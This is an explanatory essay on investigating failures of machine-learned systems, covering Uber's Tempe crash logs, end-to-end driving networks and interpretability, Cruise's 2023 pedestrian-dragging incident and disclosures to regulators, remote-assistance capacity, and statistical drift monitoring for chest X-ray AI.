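The log shows when the classifier changed the label, but not why. One passage of the report says that the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This better explains why the software assigned her no goal than why it never labelled her as a pedestrian, since the report's analysis says that the software could identify pedestrians. The analysis attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither passage explains why the label changed between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

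Several things could explain why the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. She was about 100 metres away when the lidar first detected her, so few laser pulses would have hit her. A person behind a bicycle may have resembled two of the classifier's categories at once. The software also gave priority to some sensors and to more recent observations, which could have changed the result when two categories scored closely. More training images of people pushing bicycles might help if the cause was the resemblance to two categories, but probably not if it was the priority rules.

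The published timeline contains no confidence scores either. If "vehicle" had scored 0.51 against 0.49 for the next class, the later changes in classification would be easy to understand, whereas a drop from 0.95 to 0.05 would suggest that something in the input had changed abruptly.

Uber later ran a newer version of its software on the data from the crash. This version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and would have braked in time. It kept an object's history when the label changed and allowed for jaywalkers, but the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that it also contained other changes. The test therefore doesn't show how much the original software's loss of that history mattered. To find out, Uber would have had to rerun the original software with only its handling of history changed.

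The NTSB could make its recommendations without knowing why the classifier failed. It regarded such errors as foreseeable in a system under development and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against them. Uber's engineers needed to know more because they had to improve the classifier.

### A chain of modules

The investigators could follow the failure this far because Uber's software was modular. One part detected and tracked objects, another labelled them, a third predicted their paths, and a fourth planned the car's movements. Each passed on results that people can read, such as a position, a label or a path, and the car stored these results with timestamps.

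Each module worked from the result of the one before, so the input to the path prediction was "bicycle, no history". An engineer who knew the rules could work out that the prediction would be "stationary", and what it would have been with a different label. The engineer could therefore explain the prediction from the log and the rules, as in conventional software, but could not explain the classifier's output this way, since the classifier was presumably a learned component.

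The NTSB depended on Uber for this information. Uber supplied the summary of the data and a playback of the sensor recordings, and the chief of staff of its self-driving group was a member of the investigation's vehicle automation group. Investigators could compare Uber's record of the car's speed and movements with data from Volvo's control units, and the two matched, but the report mentions no second source for the labels and predicted paths.

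### One network from camera to path

Several companies now use end-to-end systems, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi.

According to *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (2025), the first such systems built on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, mostly connected existing modules for detection, prediction and planning so that developers could train them together. Other designs drop these readable steps. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a system that compresses the images from all cameras into a small set of "scene tokens". These are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and they need not correspond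 to objects or places.

*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A network with about a billion parameters converts two seconds of video from one forward camera into 2,048 tokens of 1,408 numbers each. Four small networks, called heads, use these tokens. One produces six possible paths for the next 6.4 seconds. The others estimate the car's speed, the path it has just driven and the risk of a collision. A separate safety selector chooses one of the six paths.

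If such a car hit a pedestrian, its log could contain the six paths, their scores and the collision risk. An investigator could then tell whether the system had produced a path on which the car braked in time and rejected it, or had never produced one. But none of these outputs identifies an object, so the log could not show whether the network had mistaken the pedestrian for something else. The 2.9 million numbers in the tokens may contain this information, but nobody could find it just by reading them.

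### Auxiliary outputs

Many end-to-end systems produce readable auxiliary outputs, such as detected objects, a map of the lanes or the predicted movements of other road users. Developers train these outputs alongside the path. The usual reason, given in *Perception in Plan* (2025), is that they help the model learn useful features of the scene.

In its simplest form, training minimises a sum of errors:

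L = L_path + w · L_aux

L_path measures how far the planned path is from the correct one, L_aux measures the error of the auxiliary output, and the weight w sets how much L_aux counts. Training uses both errors to adjust the part of the network that the two outputs share. The sum does not require the path to depend on the auxiliary output, or even to agree with it.

For example, one internal feature of a network might respond to human shapes and another to anything that moves into the car's lane. The object head could rely on the shape feature and the path head on the motion feature. Nearly every crossing pedestrian in the training data would activate both, so the two outputs would agree. A person largely hidden behind a bicycle might activate only the motion feature, and the car would brake even though its object list was empty. A person standing still in the lane might activate only the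 shape feature, and the log would then show a correctly identified pedestrian and a planned path that runs through that person's position.

In Uber's modular software, deleting an object from the list would also have removed it from the planning. In an end-to-end network with parallel heads, an engineer could delete the entire object head without changing the path. Auxiliary outputs are still evidence of what the shared part of the network has registered, and they will probably agree with the path in familiar scenes. They are least trustworthy in unusual scenes, which are more likely to lead to an investigation.

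BADAS-3.0 shows that the answer can differ from one output to the next, even within one system:

| Output | Effect on the chosen path |
|---|---|
| Speed | Sets the starting speed of all six paths, but only if the car supplies no measured speed |
| Path just driven | None |
| Collision risk | Influences which of the six paths the selector chooses |

Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the speed and past-path heads after freezing the shared part of the network, so these two outputs could not have affected the path even through training. The collision risk did affect the shared part during training, and the selector uses it while the car drives. But the selector also uses the candidate path and the internal features behind it, so a high risk score in the log would not show how much the risk affected the selector's choice.

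Some designs produce little that a log could record. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) omits object detection, tracking and map segmentation as auxiliary tasks because they need too much computing power. Instead, it predicts whether points on a proposed path are on the road and the planned route, and whether they would lead to a collision. In *PerceptDrive* (2026), components that have access to extra information during training are absent when the model drives.

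Uber's own group worked on a compromise, an "interpretable" end-to-end planner trained on a perception error plus a planning error (*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). The planner compares possible paths using a cost volume, a grid that assigns a cost to each place and time. The network learns these costs only from examples of better and worse paths. An investigator could see that the grid assigned a low cost to the place where a pedestrian stood, but could not learn why from the accompanying object list.

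### The developers' case

The Tempe crash also supports end-to-end design. The sensors had followed Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the prediction module ignored her earlier positions whenever her label changed. An end-to-end network has no such rule and can, at least in principle, learn to use everything the sensors record. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a related argument for fewer, larger models. The company, which operates driverless taxis, calls a system of many specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. It prefers models that learn what matters from data over "brittle human priors". The assumption that a bicycle travels along its lane is one such prior. However, Uber could find and change the rule about earlier positions because it was separate from the rest of the system.

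Goldshmidt and colleagues stress the accuracy and speed of BADAS-3.0. They compared it with Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 times as many parameters and uses six cameras. When BADAS-3.0 was given the car's current speed, the best of its six paths was on average 44 percent closer to the path actually driven than Alpamayo's best. It produced its paths in 43 milliseconds, while Alpamayo took about five seconds. The accuracy advantage came from camera set-ups that neither model had encountered in training, and the two were about equal on the set-up they shared. These are the developers' own tests, and they compare end-to-end systems only with each other, so they don't show that such systems drive better than modular ones.

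The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, offers its end-to-end model *AutoE2E* (2026) as an "inspectable baseline". It publishes the trained model and code, so anyone can run and test them, which was not true of Uber's software, but publishing the weights does not make them interpretable. The quantitative tests use recorded drives, in which the model's decisions do not affect what happens next. Its developers say that it has not yet demonstrated validated driving in which its decisions do affect what happens next.

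Developers have also argued for readable results. A researcher at Waabi, Agro (2023), in *Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self Driving*, considered it important that a system produce representations that explain its manoeuvres, particularly after a dangerous event. Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, part of the University of York's guidance, write that end-to-end models need separate explainer models for this purpose. (Some newer driving models also write down reasons in words.)

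Waymo combines the two approaches. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, its cars use a model trained end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the model's parts exchange learned lists of numbers but also output descriptions of objects, their attributes and a map of the road. The car uses these readable outputs for safety checks while it drives, and a separate validation layer can reject a proposed path. Waymo considers this layer essential because it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system reaches a decision. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo advocates also favour Waymo, which has a large head start over newer competitors.

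In this design, a log of the objects and checks could explain why the car accepted or rejected a path, because the checks actually use the logged objects. It might not explain why the model proposed the path, because the proposal can also depend on the learned numbers. The checks can also fail if the information they receive is wrong. If a check had received "bicycle, travelling along the left lane" 2.5 seconds before the Tempe crash, that information would not have triggered a stop.

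## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023: what remote observers saw

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived, as The Autopian noted. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had nobody on board, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe. Contractors in Arizona had a video link to the car within seconds, but most of the company learned about the dragging only the next morning, and some regulators learned much later.

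In January 2024, Cruise released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had informed the authorities, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two firms' timelines and drew safety lessons that were outside the scope of both firms' work.

### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

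The pedestrian was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic stopped her in the next lane. A Nissan driven by a human hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
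| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The software correctly labels her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
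| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | Inconsistent wheel speeds make the software order a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

A deep learning model predicted the paths, and the planning software compared them with the car's own path. The software did not consider that two other road users might hit each other. The car sped up from about 15 mph when the pedestrian paused in front of the Nissan to 19.1 mph just before it braked. According to Exponent's summary, the Cruise car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have braked in time as late as 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds earlier.

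The dragging had a different cause. When the car detected a collision, its software used the object's last tracked position to determine which side of the car had been hit. At that moment most of the pedestrian's body was out of the lidar's view. The sensors detected only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person. It treated this crash as a side collision, which it rated as less severe, and ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software did not treat the position as a valid place to stop, and the car drove on after being stationary for a twentieth of a second.

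Losing the "pedestrian" label did not change how Cruise's software responded, because after a collision it treated everything that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. The errors that did affect the response were in her estimated position and in the map. An investigator with only a list of detected objects might have wrongly blamed the lost label, since changing labels had spoiled the predictions in the Tempe crash.

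The car eventually stopped because the pedestrian's legs held back a wheel, which the software classified as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have driven on for up to 100 feet. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

### What reached the remote staff

The remote assistance centre in Arizona did not supervise each car continuously. It received data when something happened, and other staff received more over the following hours.

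| Time | Data | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | 3-second clip | The collision only |
| Within seconds | Computer-generated replay with technical data | The car's direction and path |
| Within 5 seconds | Live video and sound | The car pulling over |
| 9:32 p.m. | 14-second video at medium resolution | Both impacts, but not the pullover |
| 2:14 a.m. | 45-second video from nine cameras | The whole sequence, including the dragging |
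| 2:23 a.m. | Over 100 photos and videos from the scene | Among other things, a trail of blood |

Cruise interviewed the remote staff on 10 and 12 October. According to the notes, one of them had seen the pedestrian land on the car's bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Another said that the car was already pulling over. Neither spoke to Quinn Emanuel, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. They may have understood that a person was under the car, or watched it pull over and assumed it was behaving correctly.

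Remote staff could hardly have prevented the dragging. Exponent puts attentive drivers' average response time to a hazard they expect at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. If an operator had connected five seconds after the impact and seen the video 0.3 seconds late, a stop command would have left Arizona 6.4 seconds after the impact at the earliest. The car had already ordered its own stop at 5.8 seconds. Remote staff could have helped only if the car had waited for them, and Koopman argues that it should have needed at least their permission to move again.

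At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the replay that the car had moved one or two car lengths, probably with the pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel found no other employee who had opened that data by then. It had been available for about six hours, so the delay was in examining and interpreting it.

The 45-second video was delayed partly because Cruise could not start copying the car's data until the police let it take the car back to its own premises. The software prioritized the collision video and finished it at 2:14 a.m., but did not notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed everything else. An automatic message when the video was ready would have saved four hours.

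Cruise's own records had a similar weakness. More than 100 employees opened the incident database on or after the morning of 3 October. The database logged their access but not which files they viewed, so Quinn Emanuel could not tell who had seen the photos of the blood trail.

### The video in front of the regulators

Two internal meetings, at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m., covered the dragging, and 109 people attended at least one of them. Cruise then briefed the authorities. Its staff planned to play the 45-second video and answer questions, which they described as letting the video speak for itself.

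| Audience on 3 October | Video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played twice, with connection problems | None |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator | Froze or blacked out; once, Wood paused it after the impact and did not resume | None |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Disputed | None |
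| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides | Not shown; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered it | None |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Played up to six times without problems | Yes, after officials asked |

The last meeting is almost a controlled test of whether the connection mattered. The connection worked, and officials who knew nothing about the dragging noticed that the car had moved again and asked about it. Two of the Cruise employees present, who had never seen the full video either, also noticed. The failure of Wood's home internet connection therefore affected what viewers noticed.

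A poor connection does not excuse Cruise's silence about the car's movement, because the team could have described it aloud over any connection good enough to hold the meeting. Before the NHTSA meeting, one of Cruise's lawyers had called the movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had prepared an answer in case anyone asked.

One exchange with NHTSA shows how a correct answer about data can mislead. An official asked whether remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. Wood answered yes to both. A side camera did show her lower legs throughout, but according to Exponent the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them, so the part of the system that decided whether to move no longer accounted for her.

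NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 p.m. that day. Less than an hour later, Cruise filed its first written report, which left out the pullover and the dragging, although the form calls for a description of events after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report. The ten-day report repeated the omission, and Cruise corrected it only in the thirty-day report, at GM's urging.

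It is still unclear how much of the video the DMV saw. The department stated in its later order that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic examination of Wood's computer did not settle the question. Some at Cruise also remembered a mention of a "minimal risk condition". The industry uses this term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so it would have sounded reassuring to someone who had not seen the dragging.

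The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. On 10 October it requested footage from nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact and ending when the police had the automated system switched off. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute version from six cameras, which left out the low front views that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second video, and Cruise uploaded it the same day.

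Well into the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's press staff kept telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again, and senior members of the team knew by then that it had moved.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. That finding is limited because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In an annotated summary of the report, Luu sees a clash of cultures and argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies and was probably more open than at most large ones. That may explain why so many people sat through those meetings without speaking, though it would not reassure a safety regulator.

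### Penalties

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to mention the pullover. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software. The recall affected 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's published recall notice describes the defect as an unwanted pullover that could follow a collision with a person low on the ground. NHTSA also quoted Cruise's claim that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Much of the senior management left, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce.

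Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million in California and had offered to pay $75,000. It eventually paid the CPUC $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. That admission goes considerably further than Quinn Emanuel's finding. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

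### Six gigabits a second through a mobile connection

Cruise was penalized for what it failed to disclose, and better streaming would not have prevented that. But the clips the car sent were short because, like every remotely assisted vehicle, it produced far more data than it could transmit.

A car with eight cameras, each delivering 30 images a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels, produces about 6 gigabits of video a second at 12 bits per pixel, a common format. If the mobile network lets the car send 20 megabits a second, the car has to compress live video about 300 to 1, which leaves roughly 10 kilobytes for each image. Without compression, a three-second clip from all eight cameras would take 15 minutes to send.

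Video compression saves most of its data by sending only what has changed since the previous image and by smoothing fine detail. At 300 to 1 it smooths a great deal, and a dark shape on a dark road is the kind of detail that disappears. The car can avoid this by sending less in the first place:

- ten images a second instead of 30 cuts the data to a third;
- half the width and half the height cuts it to a quarter;
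- three cameras instead of eight cuts it to three-eighths.

Together these steps reduce the data by a factor of 32, so compression of about 9 to 1 is enough and the picture stays fairly clear. But someone has to pick the three cameras, and in the San Francisco crash, a selection without the wide-angle left camera would not have shown the pedestrian's legs.

Remote observers see each image late, because the car has to capture, compress and transmit it and the observer's computer has to decode and display it. If this takes 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres before the observer sees the image. With Exponent's reaction times added, the car travels 19 to 26 metres before the observer responds, and the command still has to travel back. Remote staff can therefore decide whether a stationary car should move, but they are a poor substitute for its emergency brake.

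The delay also grows quickly when the network gets worse. If capacity drops from 20 to 5 megabits a second and the car keeps sending at the old rate, one second of video takes four seconds to transmit. The last image of that second arrives three seconds late, by which time a car at 50 km/h has moved 42 metres. For live viewing, it is usually better to discard images than to let them queue. Images recorded for a later investigation are better queued, because investigators can wait for them but cannot recreate them, so using one stream for both purposes will serve one of them badly.

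### When the component at fault selects the evidence

Before the car sends anything, it must determine whether the situation needs a human's attention, how urgent it is, which cameras matter, which part of each image needs full detail, and when the clip should begin and end. Software usually has to make these choices from its own interpretation of the scene, because no human has seen it yet.

Letting the car's software choose what to send is risky because the scenes that most need a human are often those the software has misinterpreted. A system that sent tracked objects in high resolution and the rest of the image in low resolution would make excellent use of 20 megabits in ordinary traffic. After the San Francisco impact, it would have sent the Nissan in sharp detail and the untracked pedestrian as a blur. A system that chose cameras by the type of collision would have favoured the side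 where the software had wrongly located the impact. The proposed near-miss trigger for data recorders has the same flaw if it relies on the car's own predictions.

Exponent's published text does not explain how Cruise's software chose its clips, so it is unclear whether the misjudged impact shortened them. A clip limited to the collision would be too short for this event, which continued for almost nine seconds afterwards. The new UN rules for recorders require images until seven seconds after the trigger, but footage of that length would still have ended 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest. Recording until the car has been stationary for some time would cover such cases.

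Engineers can also base part of the selection on signals that do not depend on recognising objects. The car's speed and four wheel speeds, sent 100 times a second at four bytes each, take 16 kilobits a second, less than a thousandth of the 20-megabit connection. In this case they would have shown that the car moved again after a collision and that one wheel was slipping. Together these signals justify a stop and a call to a human, though neither proves that a person is under the car. Another safeguard would be a permanent low-resolution view from all the cameras, which no component could switch off by mistake. Both safeguards use a little capacity even when nothing is wrong.

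Koopman's demand that a car wait for permission to move after a collision makes it less critical which pictures the car sends first. If the car stands still, it can send a poor picture and then better ones on request, and a delay of several seconds does no further harm to a person underneath. The drawback is that a stopped car blocks a lane and is sometimes hit from behind, so pulling over is the right response to many minor bumps. After a probable impact with a person, I expect most safety engineers would readily accept those risks.

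### When many cars ask at once

Cars that wait for remote permission can also be held up when nobody is free to give it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests had created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the road and added to the congestion.

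A calculation with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. On average about eight operators are busy, so a team of twelve is enough. Then a power cut means each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The twelve operators can answer 24 requests a minute, which keeps only 120 cars moving. The other 880 are stationary, and each waits about 36 minutes for help.

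The team was large enough for the average day, when requests arrive more or less independently. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects the whole fleet at once. Hiring enough operators for such a day would leave most of them idle the rest of the year, so companies have to reduce the number of requests instead. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

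Sending fewer requests leaves more decisions to the software, but this is compatible with the lesson of the Cruise crash. Dark signals came by the thousand, and a car can handle most of them with an ordinary traffic rule, whereas collisions with pedestrians are rare and a wrong movement afterwards can kill. A company can therefore require human approval after every suspected impact with a person using very little staff time, provided that these requests go to the front of the queue. That again depends on the car recognising how serious its situation is, and Cruise's software had rated its collision as less severe than it was.

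The rules on remote operation have become more specific since the Cruise crash. A California law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, has applied since July 2026. It requires companies to keep a telephone line for emergency services and to equip each driverless car with a voice link, so police or firefighters at the scene can talk to a remote operator. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

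These duties let people at the scene tell remote staff what the cameras missed. A firefighter can report a trapped pedestrian even if no software has recognised the pedestrian. But operators have to answer these calls too, and in a city-wide emergency the calls will come in just as the cars' own requests peak.

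## Medical devices: watching for decline over months

Investigators of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes knew to the second which part of the record to examine. A machine-learned medical device can get worse gradually, with no such moment to examine. Suppose a hospital uses software that marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and over one winter its accuracy falls from 95 to 93 percent. A radiologist who notices a mistake has no reason to think it isn't one of the expected five in a hundred, so only monitoring the trend across many X-rays can detect the decline.

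When a medical device's performance declines, its software has often not changed. The *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, lists changes in clinical practice, patients, input data and hospital infrastructure as causes of drift. User behaviour, workflow and new clinical guidelines can also affect how a device performs. A new X-ray machine with higher contrast might be enough to cause drift.

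### Inputs, outputs and confirmed outcomes

A hospital can track the inputs, such as patients' ages, image brightness, or a compressed version of each image, to detect changes in their overall mix. The check in EASA's landing example detects single unfamiliar images instead. If the share of patients over 80 doubles, every one of their X-rays may pass that check even though the mix has changed.

The outputs are just as quick to collect. If the software normally marks 12 out of 100 X-rays as abnormal and now marks 18, the cause could be an influenza outbreak or an increase in false alarms.

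Measuring accuracy requires a third kind of data, the confirmed outcome. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance calls this the "reference standard" and defines it as the best available representative truth about a patient's condition. For a chest X-ray, it might be a CT scan, a biopsy or the agreement of several radiologists.

| Quantity | When it is available | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The same day | The same findings start to mean something different |
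| Outputs | The same day | More false alarms and more misses cancel out |
| Accuracy against confirmed outcomes | Days to months later | Errors in patients whose outcome nobody confirms |

Accuracy is the most informative of these because it is the only one that measures errors. A device can get worse while its inputs stay the same, and inputs can change a lot without any harm to patients. Accuracy is also the slowest to measure, because a doctor may need months of follow-up scans to be sure that a spot on the lung is harmless. Most patients with a normal X-ray never have a second test that could show the software was wrong.

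### The number of cases needed to detect a two-point fall

The delay is easy to underestimate, because chance makes monthly accuracy go up and down even if nothing has changed. Statisticians calculate the number of confirmed cases they need from four choices: the normal accuracy *p*₀, the lower accuracy *p*₁ they want to detect, the risk of a false alarm, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a real fall. The usual approximation is

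n = [ (z_α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + z_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

For a one-sided test (one that detects only a fall) with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645. For 80 percent power, z_β is 0.842. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 percent, the hospital then needs ((1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.255) / 0.02)², or about 822 cases. It would expect 41 errors in those cases at the old accuracy and 58 at the new one, and it would raise an alarm at 52 or more.

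If the hospital processes 100 X-rays a day and confirms 5 percent of them, it needs 16,440 X-rays, which takes 164 days.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Confirmed cases needed | All cases, if 5% are confirmed | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3,118 | 62,360 | 624 |
| 93% | 822 | 16,440 | 164 |
| 90% | 150 | 3,000 | 30 |

Over those 164 days, the software would make about 330 more errors than before, and the test would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the decline. If each confirmation takes a month, the alarm would come a month later.

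The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the hospital knows the old accuracy exactly and that the confirmed outcomes are correct. If the hospital has to estimate the old accuracy from an earlier period, it needs about 1,740 confirmed cases in each period. It could realistically have to do this, because FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, so the manufacturer's figure of 95 percent may never have applied to this hospital. If 3 percent of the confirmed outcomes are wrong, independently of the software's errors, the apparent accuracy falls only from 92.3 to 90.4 percent, and the number of cases needed rises to about 1,330.

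A more serious problem is that the confirmed 5 percent are rarely a random sample, because patients whose X-ray the software marked as abnormal are more likely to get a CT scan. If nearly all the confirmed cases come from this group, the hospital is measuring how often an abnormal mark is right, and it would see no decline if the software started to miss more disease.

The obvious remedy is to have radiologists re-examine a random sample of X-rays. At five minutes each, 822 X-rays take about 69 hours. A hospital that reviews 20 percent of its X-rays would have enough cases after 41 days. Alternatively, the manufacturer can pool data, since ten such hospitals together reach 822 confirmed cases in 16 days. But pooling hides local failures. If accuracy drops to 75 percent at one of the ten hospitals and stays at 95 percent at the others, the pooled figure is 93 percent. The manufacturer would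 see a mild general decline even though the device had become dangerous at one hospital.

Manufacturers with many customers also have to expect false alarms. A manufacturer that tests 200 hospitals separately at the 5 percent level will get about ten per round even if nothing is wrong at any of them.

### A drift test, step by step

Since confirmed outcomes take so long, engineers test whether the inputs or outputs have changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a standard test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To apply it to two periods, an engineer takes these steps:

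1. Draw a sample of X-rays from a reference period, for example 500 images from one month, and another 500 from a later month.
2. Reduce each image to a short list of numbers. Kore and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them, which gave 512 numbers per image. Their second method used the 14 outputs of the diagnostic model itself, and a third combined both.
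3. Calculate how similar the images are within each sample and between the two samples. MMD (squared) is the average similarity within the old sample, plus the average within the new one, minus twice the average between them. It is close to zero if the samples come from the same population.
4. Mix all 1,000 images, split them at random into two groups of 500, and calculate MMD again. Repeat this many times to find out how large it gets by chance.
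5. Count how often the random splits gave a value at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as drift.

For example, if the average similarity is 0.62 within the old sample, 0.66 within the new one and 0.60 between them, the squared MMD is 0.62 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.08. If 12 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.08, the p-value is about 0.01, which triggers an alarm for the engineer.

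None of these steps needs a confirmed outcome. At 100 X-rays a day, 500 new images take five days to collect. But running the test every month would give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year, assuming the tests were independent. The result also doesn't identify what has changed. The 512 numbers have no medical meaning, and Kore and colleagues know of no trustworthy automatic way to find the cause.

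### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

COVID-19 was an unusually clear case for comparing such tests with accuracy figures. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They used 10,000 images to adapt an existing neural network to recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and left those images out of the rest of the study.

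The pandemic changed the images from March 2020. A previously uncommon pattern, cloudy patches in both lungs, rapidly became more common, and fewer patients came with other illnesses. Radiologists could see both changes easily.

The accuracy figures did not reveal these changes. The main figure, the AUROC averaged over all 14 findings, stayed roughly level through the first wave. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with a finding than to one without it. The combined drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, although with a delay. Some delay is inevitable with this design because each comparison drew 500 images from a window of 30 days or more, which first had to fill with pandemic patients.

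One reason for the flat line is that the AUROC does not depend on how common a disease is. A device might detect 90 percent of diseased patients and clear 90 percent of healthy ones. If the share of patients with the disease falls from 10 to 2 percent, the AUROC need not change, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from 50 to about 16 percent. Another reason is that the scores are averaged across findings. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards one hospital site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual findings moved more. The individual scores were also noisy, and someone would have to monitor 14 of them.

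The experiment shows that stable accuracy is poor evidence that the patients are the same. It does not show that the model had become dangerous without a change in AUROC. The model may have worked well on the new patients, since the cloudy patches resemble findings it could already detect. Kore and colleagues would use a drift alarm to decide when to do a proper re-evaluation, which seems to me the right use for it.

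The flat line is also hard to trust because the "correct" answers came from software that extracted diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. If the patients change, such software can start making different errors, so the standard changes along with the model's performance. Manual checking can also miss a change. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, and the device is wrong for 5 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The error rate in the sample is 6.5 percent. If women later make up half the patients, the true rate is 12.5 percent, but the rate in the sample is still 6.5 percent. A drift alarm would at least prompt the hospital to change the sample.

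The tests were also more sensitive to simulated shifts in some patient groups than in others. Kore and colleagues replaced part of the later sample with patients from one group, using 4,000 images in each sample. The combined test detected a 5 percent replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30 percent for patients aged 65 and over. These replacements raised the younger group's share from 6 percent to about 11 percent and the older group's from 62 percent to about 73 percent. Shifts were easier to detect in the rarer age group, but the pattern reversed for inpatients and outpatients, and the researchers could not explain it. They call the uneven sensitivity a hint of inequity, because a hospital could miss changes that affect only some groups.

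With 500 images, the test never came close to detecting a shift towards male patients, even when half the later sample was replaced with images of men. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40 percent replacement, which would raise the proportion of men to 70 percent if half the original patients were men. The COVID-19 test presumably succeeded with 500 images because the pandemic changed far more than the proportion of men. A small clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000, which removes the test's advantage over confirmed outcomes for gradual changes.

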